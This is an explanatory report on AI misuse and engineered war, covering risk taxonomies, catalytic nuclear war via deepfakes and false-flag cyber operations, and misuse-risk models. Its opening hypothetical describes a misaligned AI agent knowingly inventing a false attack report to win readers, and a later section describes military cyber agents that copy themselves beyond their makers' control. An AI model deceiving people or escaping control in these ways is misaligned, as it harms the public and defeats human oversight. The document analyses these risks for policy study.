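# Deliberate misuse and engineered conflict as routes to AI catastrophe

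## What deliberate misuse and engineered conflict mean

Deliberate misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of an AI system by a person, group or state that intends to cause harm. Engineered conflict is conflict that one actor deliberately sets off between other parties or inside a state. An actor can use AI to create the provocation, such as a forged recording or a computer intrusion that seems to come from someone else. The two ideas overlap, but either can occur without the other. A terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen misuses AI but does not start a war between others. Governments also provoked wars long before computers existed. Researchers who study how AI could lead to catastrophe disagree about how much of the danger comes from provoked war, other kinds of misuse, accidents, competition, and systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

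A hypothetical case helps to separate these pathways. Two neighbouring states with nuclear weapons have spent a month threatening each other over a border. One night each government receives a false report that the other side will attack before morning. Each puts its forces on alert, then sees the other's alert, which seems to confirm the report.

Suppose a third government made the report because it would gain from a war between the two. Its intelligence service used AI tools to forge recordings of generals on each side and passed them off as leaks from the rival's own staff. This is deliberate misuse, and it is also engineered conflict because the aim is a war between others. It is a false-flag operation too, meaning a hostile act made to look like someone else's work.

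The same events could happen that night without the third government. A news agency that uses a chatbot to draft its bulletins could publish a false report of imminent attack because the chatbot garbled two old notices of military exercises. This would be an accident, meaning unintended harm that comes from an error in a system or in its use.

Or the agency uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Its operators want accurate news, but training has given the agent a different aim, to attract as many readers as it can, so it invents the report knowing it is false. This is called misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

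Finally, suppose no agency or forger is involved. Both militaries have rushed automated warning systems into service because each fears being slower, and each system misclassifies the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack. This is structural risk, meaning danger that comes from competition or incentives among many actors, with no single one at fault.

From inside either capital the four nights look the same.

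### How the main classifications divide the pathways

By 2019, writers on AI policy commonly divided the risks into misuse by people and accidental failures of the systems. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, whether a person abusing the technology or a system misbehaving. They pointed to the European railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to bring on a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions. Neither category covers this case, because nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective, on which the level of risk in many situations would hardly change if one agent behaved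 differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

Four years later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) grouped the risks by cause under four headings: malicious use (intentional), AI race (structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). The main change is the separate heading for rogue AIs. In the 2019 scheme, a system that worked against its makers would have counted as an accident, along with a self-driving car that misunderstood its surroundings. War appears mostly under the AI race, where the worry is automated fighting that escalates before people can intervene. Malicious use covers bioterrorism, the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, and propaganda, censorship and surveillance. A war that a third party provokes could go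 under malicious use or the AI race.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because developers defend against hostile users and hostile systems by different means. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks.) In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations or systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented the harm.

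A government might train its own model to forge provocations and start a conflict. Read literally, the phrase about the developer's intent would exclude this from misuse, because the government is the developer. That reading suits a company deciding how to protect its own products, but for catastrophe in general, intent to harm is a better criterion for misuse, whoever built the system.

Reducing the risk of misalignment can also increase the risk of misuse. A system that does exactly what its user wants would never invent a report for reasons of its own, but it might forge one on request. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that alignment need not do so in principle.

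*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and coded them on three causal axes. Entity records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk. Intent records whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether it comes before or after deployment. Each axis also has an "other" value for mixed or unclear cases. The forger and the misaligned agent share a value for intent, because both act on purpose, but differ on entity. Of the coded risks, 42 per cent are coded as caused by AI systems and 38 per cent by human decisions, while intentional and unintentional causes account for 35 per cent each. These shares reflect what earlier writers chose to list, not how likely or severe the risks are.

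*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. They warn that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" differently, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Their chapter on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy. The report has no section on war, but this is not a judgment of how likely war is, since Bengio and colleagues present their list as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

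Applying each scheme's definitions to the invented case gives roughly these placements:

| | Third party's forgery | Chatbot's error | Misaligned agent | Racing militaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Organizational risk | Rogue AI | AI race |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, if the developer objects | Mistake | Misalignment | Structural risk |
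| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional | AI, unintentional | AI, intentional | Human or other, unintentional |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction (reliability) | Malfunction (nearest to loss of control) | No matching section |

### Where engineered conflict falls between the categories

Engineered conflict is hard to classify because one war can involve both a deliberate act and an error, with different people responsible for each. Suppose someone uses a forgery to provoke a war between two governments. Every classification scheme has a category for the forgery, but the governments' responses are harder to place. The leaders who order the first strike may sincerely but wrongly believe that they are defending their country. Their part is inadvertent escalation, in which people make a conflict grow by taking steps they did not expect to have that effect.

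AI may also be involved twice, if one tool helps forge the recording and a second system, in the deceived state's own intelligence service, marks it as genuine. If the staff accept that judgement because a machine made it, they show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. The method of Slattery and colleagues requires a single value on each axis when coding such a war, although the provoker fits "human, intentional", the deceived leaders "human, unintentional" and the faulty system "AI, unintentional". Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks emerge from the interaction of human decisions and AI behaviour, and that earlier taxonomies rarely theorised this interaction.

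Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint about the last causal step applies with particular force to provoked wars. In an ordinary case of misuse, the last step at least leads to the culprit, but in a provoked war it leads to a frightened government. An inquiry that stopped there would record a tragic misjudgement and miss the provoker. Looking only at the provoker can also mislead. If the two states were so tense, and their warning systems so hasty, that almost any false alarm would have started a war, removing this one provoker would have left the danger much as it was. By Shah and colleagues' test for structural risk, such a war is structural even though somebody planned it. If only a skilful and well-timed forgery could have moved the two governments to fight, misuse is the better description.

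Negligence is also hard to place in the scheme. *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the two-way split, and one commenter understood it to mean that much of the danger may come from negligent events, which are unintended but not simply accidents. Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that the word "accident" does not excuse anyone when applied to a product, since people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them. He takes "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

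A crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount shows how hard these categories can be to separate. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a person, and early commentators blamed its vision system. The car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake under pressure to impress a new chief executive with a smooth ride. A military that skipped checks on a warning system because it feared a rival would be in a similar position, and someone trying to provoke a conflict could exploit the omission without having caused it.

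Engineered conflict can begin without two nuclear powers being involved. Forged evidence of a massacre might set off a civil war, or draw outside patrons into one. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) observe that research on AI and war has focused almost exclusively on the great powers. They study civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving non-state groups, and judge that more such conflict is likely to raise the probability of war between great powers as AI advances, partly because patrons end up on opposing sides and partly because disinformation damages communication in a crisis. They do not estimate the size of this effect, but their judgement is still a good reason to include violence within a single state in the definition.

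### Catalytic war and nuclear command and control

The best-studied kind of engineered conflict is catalytic war, in which a third party provokes a war between two states. The term comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction but is left unchanged by it, as the provoker hopes to be left unharmed by the war. The main fear during the Cold War, which never came true, was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately provoke a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union.

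The idea dates back to at least 1962, when the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962). James Johnson applied it to AI in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, using fictional scenarios involving forged videos and disguised cyberattacks.

A false report might be enough to trigger a nuclear launch because of how nuclear command and control works. This is the system of people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use. Early-warning satellites and radars watch for launches. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and detecting it, assessing the data and transmitting orders take up part of that time, so a leader may have only minutes to decide. The pressure is greatest under launch on warning, a posture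 in which a state fires its own missiles on the evidence of its sensors, before the incoming ones land. A state that can absorb an attack and still retaliate has a secure second strike, so it can wait. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that AI might weaken this security by helping an enemy track missiles and submarines, which would give even a defensively minded government a motive to escalate early in a crisis.

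Designers of these systems try to meet two requirements, which the Modern War Institute article calls "always-never". The weapons must always be ready when a legitimate authority gives the order, and must never go off by accident or be used by anyone else. A catalytic attack can get around the second requirement because the legitimate authority is tricked into giving a valid order, so the provoker doesn't need to touch a weapon or steal a code.

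Some features of how states run their nuclear forces make that easier. Many states run conventional and nuclear forces through shared sensors and networks, so an intrusion aimed at one can look like an attack on the other. A government may also delegate launch authority in advance, for example to submarine commanders who could lose contact with the capital. Hendrycks and colleagues retell a case from October 1962, when American ships dropped small depth charges on a Soviet submarine near Cuba. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its crew did not know whether a world war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it.

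The remaining safeguard is attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack or made a piece of false evidence. The track of a missile fired from land leads back to its launch site, but for a cyberattack or a forged recording, investigators have to piece together clues, and a careful provoker will have planted false ones or removed real ones. This can take far longer than a missile's flight, so a government with a launch-on-warning policy might learn who deceived it only after it had launched.

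### "Catastrophic" and "existential"

In this literature, "catastrophic" and "existential" refer to different degrees of harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe catastrophic events as those with "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people". Existential risks are the narrower class of catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. Shah and colleagues instead use "severe harm" for incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity as a whole. None of these definitions specifies a number of deaths.

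The vagueness matters little in extreme cases. A nuclear exchange that destroyed the cities of the two states in the invented case would be catastrophic on any reading. Whether it was also existential would depend on whether other powers joined in and whether the survivors could rebuild. A border skirmish that ended in a week would be neither, even if a forger had used the most advanced AI in the world to start it. Civil wars are harder to classify. One may kill hundreds of thousands of people without threatening humanity, and Kempkey and colleagues treat such wars mainly as causes of something larger, such as a great-power war or catastrophic terrorism.

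## The case that AI lets a third party start a war between others

Many strategists have dismissed catalytic war as unworkable, partly because a terrorist group is so unlikely to obtain a nuclear weapon. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that a provoker no longer needs one and has only to frighten nuclear-armed states into using theirs. He writes that setting off such a chain of attack and retaliation is "fast becoming a more accessible and plausible alternative" to acquiring a nuclear weapon or building a crude one.

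This claim is comparative, so its strength depends on how hard the alternative is. A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the few states that make these materials guard them. Deceiving a nuclear state could be far easier than acquiring a nuclear weapon and still be very hard. Johnson also mentions a "dirty bomb" alongside an improvised nuclear device. A dirty bomb only scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives and takes much less skill to build, so it is less obvious that deception would be easier than building one.

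Johnson developed the argument in his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023). Stratheia's *Book Review* reports that the book's chapter on catalytic war describes the danger as a new "Nth country problem", after the Cold War worry about how many more countries would get the bomb. According to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), another review of the book, any state or group with offensive AI could exploit existing nuclear arsenals, even if no further country acquires nuclear weapons. The number of actors who can upset a nuclear standoff would then grow.

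Arms Control Today notes that Johnson uses "AI" as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyber tools, satellites and even 3D printing, so some of the danger he describes would exist without machine learning. He also treats provocation as only one of several sources of nuclear danger, and his book centres on inadvertent escalation. It opens with a story of a war between China and the United States that lasts less than two hours and kills millions. According to Stratheia, the cause of that war is blind trust in automated systems.

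### Why he thinks deception has become easier

In a summary of his case written for the Modern War Institute, Johnson names three features of the digital age that make nuclear crises harder to manage: information complexity, greater automation of nuclear command and control, and disinformation. He expects them to reinforce one another.

He uses "information complexity" to mean that modern forces collect more data than their staffs can check. The US Navy has reported being overwhelmed by the output of its own information systems. The US Air Force speaks of volume, velocity, variety and veracity, meaning that more data arrives, faster and in more formats, and much of it is noise. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the Air Force alone owns over 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that many networks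 outside the nuclear forces feed into the wider enterprise or could do so. Every extra source is another place where false information might enter, and it leaves staff less time to find out where any given item came from.

Johnson argues that leaders who lack reliable information in a crisis, or who have too much unreliable information, may abandon their usual caution and strike first. They are also prone to "cognitive consistency", the habit of seeing what one expects to see, so a government that already believes its rival is planning an attack will need less evidence to be convinced of one.

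Some experts think AI would make nuclear forces safer, because it could sort large amounts of data and give commanders a clearer picture. Johnson notes this argument but worries that automation bias can lead staff to miss a real warning that the software has filtered out, or to accept a false one that it has flagged. A third party trying to provoke a war wants the false alarm, and if staff defer to the software, it may only need to fool the software.

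A third party that wants to provoke a war can use disinformation. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023), Byman, Gao and colleagues observe that nearly any actor in a conflict can now generate realistic audio, video and text of an opponent's political and military leaders. (A deepfake is a recording or image that AI has fabricated or altered so that it seems real.) Johnson cites research suggesting that people accept or reject a fake according to what they already believe, so even a fake that is easy to debunk can find an audience. One of his examples needed no advanced technology. In 2014, residents of a Louisiana parish received text messages about a toxic leak from a chemical plant explosion that never happened, and fake news outlets and a doctored video then spread the story.

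Two of the three conditions, information complexity and automation, are features of the target state, while disinformation comes from the provoker. Even skilful disinformation would fail against a government that kept its warning systems separate from outside data and made its decisions slowly. The case that AI could enable catalytic war therefore depends partly on how nuclear states have chosen to organise themselves, and it is stronger for some pairs of rivals than for others. Johnson singles out North Korea, Pakistan and India as states with less robust command systems or a greater fear for their survival.

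### Three scenarios

In Johnson's cyber false-flag scenario, a non-state group deceives two nuclear rivals at once by manipulating data, flooding social media or similar means. Each state thinks the other is responsible. One concludes that an attack is coming and strikes first. The other, which planned nothing, sees unprovoked aggression and retaliates. Johnson explains the haste by arguing that leaders in a crisis are disposed to think the worst of each other and so are less likely to insist on a thorough investigation of who was responsible.

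Johnson calls it a "double-sided catalytic attack" when a third party deceives both governments, as the forged recordings did in the invented case of the two neighbours. This has an advantage over deceiving one side, because a government that hasn't been fooled has no reason to be afraid and can answer an accusation calmly. When both have been fooled, each has evidence of hostility that it considers solid, and the other's precautions seem to confirm it. Denials don't help much, because a guilty government would deny it too. But the attack also leaves traces in two capitals, and if the governments compared their evidence, they might notice that each was accusing the other of the same thing on the same night.

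A cyber operation can be alarming without imitating an attack. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes a scenario in which the United States, in a conflict with Russia, wrongly concludes that its early-warning system is under cyberattack. Because American missile defences use early-warning data, Washington might reason that Moscow was trying to weaken those defences before launching nuclear missiles. A third party could cause the same alarm with an intrusion that Washington blamed on Russia. The article adds that the operation might look relatively benign to whoever began it, so a spy looking for information could have the same effect as someone who wanted a war. Washington would find it hard to tell the spy's inadvertent escalation from a deliberate provocation.

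In the second scenario, someone floods social media and crowdsourcing platforms during a period of tension with fabricated satellite images and location data that seem to show one state's mobile missile launchers on the move. Even genuine movements would be ambiguous, because a state moves launchers out of their bases both to prepare to fire and to protect them from a first strike. The rival state cannot establish whether the images are real, its generals press for a response, and it launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike.

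Johnson gives this story other possible endings. Technical countermeasures might expose the fabrication in time, or the accused state might use a private diplomatic channel to persuade its rival that the launchers never moved. He is less hopeful about stopping the material once it has gone viral. The scenario is distinctive because the provoker reaches governments without touching a military network. It works through analysts outside government, who examine commercial satellite images and posted videos and whose findings governments now read.

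In the deepfake scenario, a third government hires hackers to fake a video of one state's senior commanders plotting a pre-emptive strike on another. The hackers leak the video into the second state's AI-assisted intelligence systems, and the second state attacks. The first state then fears a decapitating strike, which would kill its leaders before they could respond, so it escalates quickly while it still can.

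This plot depends on intelligence systems taking in outside material, and many do. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how armed forces are adopting AI decision-support tools, which generally work better with more data, creating pressure to mix secret intelligence with commercial and public sources. It reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to both kinds of data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article mentions no forger, but the episode shows how a wrong conclusion from mixed data can bring two nuclear powers close to an armed encounter. A forger would be trying to cause the same mistake.

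### The five links in a plot

Johnson's scenarios differ, but in each one five things have to happen in order before a provocation becomes a war. The division into five steps is this report's, since Johnson tells his scenarios as stories.

1. Someone makes the attempt.
2. The false evidence or disguised attack reaches people who can order the use of force, or those who advise them.
3. They believe it.
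4. They act before anyone corrects the error.
5. The other side escalates.

AI affects some of these links more than others. It makes attempts cheaper and forgeries more convincing. Where a government uses AI to gather and sort intelligence, AI may also help the forgery reach senior leaders. How quickly those leaders act depends more on missile flight times, launch postures and the law than on the forger. Once one state has attacked, the provoker needs to do nothing more, because the other side is responding to a real attack. Exposing the forgery at that stage might help end the war, but it would be too late to prevent it.

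The chance that an attempt leads to war is the product of the chances of each later link, given that the earlier ones have held. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that each of the four remaining links has a 50 per cent chance. About 6 per cent of attempts would then lead to war (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the attempt came during a crisis, and belief, hasty action and escalation each became 90 per cent likely, the figure would rise to about 36 per cent (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Because a crisis makes several steps more likely at once, and a patient provoker can wait for one, a plot with many steps can be more likely to succeed than it looks when each step is treated as a separate hurdle.

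Low cost matters for the same reason. A group that can make forgeries can keep trying, while a group that could build only one bomb would have one chance to use it. Ten independent attempts with a 6 per cent chance each would give nearly even odds of at least one success. This overstates the advantage, because real attempts would not be independent: the first forgery to be exposed would put everyone on guard. Johnson's scenarios give only a sentence or two to the step from believing a forgery to launching a nuclear strike, and evidence from real crises makes that step the most doubtful part of them.

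### One leader and a few minutes

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the most detailed recent argument about how a forgery might reach a leader and leave too little time to correct it. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), published in *Foreign Affairs*, begins with existing commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States has said that a human will stay "in the loop" for any decision to use them, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle of human control. These commitments address the fear that a machine might launch the weapons, but they do not protect against a forgery that deceives the human in control.

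A third party would have to deceive very few people to provoke an American nuclear strike, because American law lets the president order one without consulting anyone, whether in retaliation or as a first use. Nobody can recall a land-based missile once it has left its silo. The United States and Russia are also both ready to launch on warning. *When it comes to nukes and AI*, an article from December 2025, puts the president's time to decide at two or three minutes at most. Dumbacher notes, however, that American policy also lets the president wait until a weapon has landed. Waiting would give investigators more time, but the president would have to choose it while believing that missiles were on their way.

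Forged material could reach the president by an official route or a private one. When the early-warning system reports a threat, officials try to confirm it from other sources, which Dumbacher says might include satellite data on known military sites, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. A deepfake in one of the public sources could therefore seem to confirm the threat. Officers and political appointees then choose what to pass upwards and how to present it. The private route is more direct, since Donald Trump looks at deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. Dumbacher suspects that policymakers may trust what they see on their own devices over an intelligence assessment.

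In her account, the forger also has an easier task than in Johnson's scenarios. A forged video could lead an American leader to mistake a real Russian missile test for the start of an offensive, or real Chinese live-fire exercises for an assault on an American ally, without showing an attack itself. The radar data would be accurate, and the video would provide false evidence of hostile intent. This is more plausible than a leader ordering a nuclear strike because of a video alone, since in that case the sensors would show no missiles.

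Dumbacher adds a technical reason to distrust AI in early warning. Engineers usually train such a system on many examples of what it must recognise, but there have been no nuclear attacks since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A detection system would have to learn from missile tests, records of objects in space and synthetic data. Its errors would be hard to predict, and they would be hard to catch because people often cannot see why an AI system reached its conclusion. She cites research in which people with average familiarity with AI tended to defer to its output, even on matters of national security.

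Dumbacher's essay covers deepfakes from any source and errors that nobody intended, not third parties in particular. Her argument supports the middle of the chain, where a false item arrives, someone believes it and time runs out. That part works the same way whoever made the forgery.

### Warnings from American commanders

In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Honolulu that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. He said his own staff had been playing pranks on him with AI, and that an outsider probably could not have told the deepfakes from the real thing. Defense One reported the speech under the headline *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. Bradley's quoted remarks support Johnson less directly than the headline suggests.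 He spoke of the United States losing the unity of effort it needs to deter or defend against an attack, and did not describe anyone provoking a war between two others.

Lost confidence is almost the opposite of the problem in the scenarios, where leaders believe too much. A military counter-intelligence official told Defense One that every source of information would become increasingly suspect. A government that distrusted its sources might be harder to provoke, because it would doubt the forged video, but it would also be harder to reassure. If a rival sent genuine proof that its launchers had never left their base, the government might think the proof was also fake. This makes it more likely that leaders would act before accepting a correction.

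Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command, gave a related warning the same month. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* quotes him on deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns that aim to manipulate perceptions and "constrain political decision space". He also thought that AI might let adversaries speed up cyberattacks and targeting, shortening the time for decisions and raising the risk of escalation. He was talking about rival states acting directly against the United States. The two speeches are good evidence that senior commanders take AI-enabled deception seriously, but weak evidence for catalytic war.

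### Who might want such a war

The classic suspect is a weaker state, with or without nuclear weapons. It might hope that two stronger rivals would ruin each other, or want to drag a powerful ally into a fight it could not win alone. A faction losing a civil war has the same reason to fake evidence of an atrocity to bring in a patron. War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, has published a similar warning that states or other groups could exploit hackable automated systems to try to start a nuclear war between their enemies.

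A state that provokes a war between others has territory and a population to lose. It would come through unchanged, like a catalyst, only if the war stayed between the two victims and neither discovered the truth. Fallout, economic collapse and the spread of fighting to allies could all reach the provoker. If the secret came out while either victim still had weapons, the provoker would be the next target. A government would have to be desperate, or very confident in its concealment, to accept those risks.

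A third party can make its role harder to trace by hiring a proxy. In Johnson's deepfake scenario, a government employs hackers. He also imagines a group, potentially acting for a state, that begins a propaganda campaign after a terrorist attack has already set India and Pakistan against each other. Investigators who find the hackers may still fail to identify the government that hired them. The hackers need not want a war or even know that one is the purpose, since money would be enough motive. But using a proxy involves more people who could talk, defect or make a mistake, so the sponsor gains deniability and loses some control.

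Johnson mentions actors with an "apocalyptic worldview", for whom mass destruction may be the point. The threat of retaliation restrains governments, but it means little to people who welcome the end of the world or have no territory to strike. Such groups have historically been limited by what they could do, and Johnson concedes that an attack on early-warning systems would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups. He expects AI to lower that barrier, above all for manipulating information, which is easier than breaking into a nuclear network. If he is right, AI makes the largest difference for the actors whom deterrence restrains least. State intelligence services could already forge documents and disguise intrusions, so AI mainly saves them time and money.

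## The case that deliberate misuse is the main danger

Someone who uses AI to make a weapon or take over a state depends on far fewer mistakes by other people than a third party trying to start a war between others, who has to deceive governments and then rely on them to fight. On this view, human intent is the most direct route to catastrophe, and an AI system that does exactly what its user wants makes such a catastrophe easier to cause.

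The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* therefore considers what could still go wrong if the alignment problem were solved. Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The overview describes wars fought with new weapons, totalitarian rule that AI makes stable, and "decay", in which cheap weapons, fragile automated infrastructure or the loss of shared truth leave society permanently vulnerable to collapse. It rates war as perhaps the most concerning of these, because new technologies have often proved destructive through war, and because AI-assisted bioweapons and autonomous cyberweapons seem feasible soon, may be cheap and would be hard to regulate. It also allows that automating military command could lower the risk in some scenarios by making decisions more precise and considered.

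Hendrycks and colleagues had already called AI's potential to empower malicious actors "one of the most severe threats humanity will face in the coming decades". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, returned to the theme in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His main concerns include "misuse for destruction", "misuse for seizing power" and "autonomy risks", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. These statements present misuse as a grave danger, which is a weaker claim than that it outranks every other pathway. Much of the case for the stronger claim depends on how many people might soon be able to do the harm.

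### The argument from numbers

Suppose that each of N actors has the same chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, whatever the others do. Each actor has a 1 − p chance of not causing one, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance rises with the number of actors even if no individual becomes more dangerous. If p is one in a thousand, the yearly chance is about 9.5 per cent with 100 actors and about 63 per cent with 1,000.

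| Yearly chance per actor (p) | 100 actors | 1,000 actors | 10,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Sotos (2017) used this model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long a civilisation would last once many of its members could end it. He was writing about biotechnology, not AI. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − p)^(Ny), and the chance of disaster reaches one half after roughly 0.7/(Np) years. For 1,000 actors, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing disaster, that is about eight months.

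To estimate how large N could become, Sotos counted the people who had authored five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found almost 180,000. A later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), assigns each of them a one-in-a-million yearly chance of creating a civilisation-ending plague and calculates a median survival time of 3.8 years. This assumes that all of them could do it, which nobody believes of today's biologists. Sotos meant the count as a stand-in for the people who could exploit such a technique if someone discovered it, and he says that far fewer of them actually engineer organisms. To address the objection that an attack would need a lot of money, the later paper also considers only 2,755 actors. At one in a million each, the median rises to 251 years, but it falls to 4.2 years if one of them has a 15 per cent yearly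 chance.

Hendrycks and colleagues apply this argument to AI. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number. If AI assistants gave the skills to orders of magnitude more people, the risk would also grow by orders of magnitude. But proportionality holds only while N times p is small. In the table, going from 100 to 1,000 actors when p is one in a thousand multiplies the risk by less than seven. A larger problem is that the formula may not describe real attackers at all.

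### Independence and the choice of p

Would-be attackers are not independent if they all rely on the same tool. Suppose 1,000 people can do harm only with the help of one AI model, whose safeguards fail in one year out of ten. Each person has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year when the safeguards fail, and no chance in other years. Each person's average chance is then one in a thousand a year, but the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is about 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the attackers were independent. However, a year in which the safeguards fail would have about ten disasters on average. Members of one group are not independent either, so a thousand people in a hundred cells of ten, with each cell acting as a unit, count as a hundred actors.

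Actors also differ in how likely they are to act, and Sotos points out that this raises the risk for a given average. If one of the thousand people is certain to act and the rest never will, the average is still one in a thousand, but disaster is certain. He has in mind somebody who learns the skills in order to end civilisation. Uncertainty about p, which he does not discuss, has the opposite effect. Suppose everyone's chance is equally likely to be two in a thousand or zero. The average is again one in a thousand, but the chance of a disaster that year drops to about 43 per cent.

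Nobody can measure p, the yearly chance that a capable actor would end civilisation, because it has never happened. When Sotos wrote, he put the number of capable actors at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, and their record is a poor guide to how a biologist or a cult would behave. His best answer is that even a very low p produces a worrying risk. With 10,000 capable people and a yearly chance of one in ten million each, the risk reaches 1 per cent in ten years, which he thinks is short compared with the time it takes to develop defences. Better defences would lower the risk by reducing N, the number of capable actors, since he counts only those who could both make a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale.

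His p also covers every reason an actor might trigger the disaster, and he lists hate, mental illness, ineptitude and designs that do not fail safely. The model is therefore good support for the claim that spreading a catastrophic capability is dangerous, but it cannot show how much of that danger comes from intent. Someone who worried only about laboratory accidents could use the same equation.

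The risk of misuse depends on who the newcomers would be. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that most individual attackers are disturbed people whose behaviour is unpredictable and irrational, and that the unskilled ones might have gained the most from AI. If he is right, AI could raise both N and the average p, because it would add people whose lack of skill had been keeping them harmless. But he also cites evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, so ignorance is unlikely to be the only thing that has held attackers back, and an assistant that removed it might leave other barriers in place.

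### Weapons, infrastructure and released agents

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues use the attack to show that some people want to destroy everything, and they fear that AI could help the next such group get the means to do it. They worry most about pathogens, because one successful release can spread around the world before anyone mounts a defence. Amodei also wrote that biology worried him most, because of its destructive potential and the difficulty of defending against it. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds a practical reason to put biology and cyber operations ahead of autonomous drones. Drones face hardware constraints, while software that helps design a pathogen or a cyber intrusion faces fewer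 practical barriers.

States have their own reasons to build AI weapons that threaten civilian life. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect governments to want agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. Electricity, fuel and water are attractive targets because a state can coerce an enemy by threatening mass civilian deaths. A small power without nuclear weapons might also want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from its networks. Unlike physical weapons, which run out of fuel and ammunition, a software agent can copy itself and carry on. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

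The paper only partly supports the misuse view. It warns that rogue actors might get hold of such an agent, which would be ordinary misuse, but its main concern is that the agent's makers will lose control of it. In that scenario, the state intends a threat or a limited attack and ends up with a catastrophe it did not intend.

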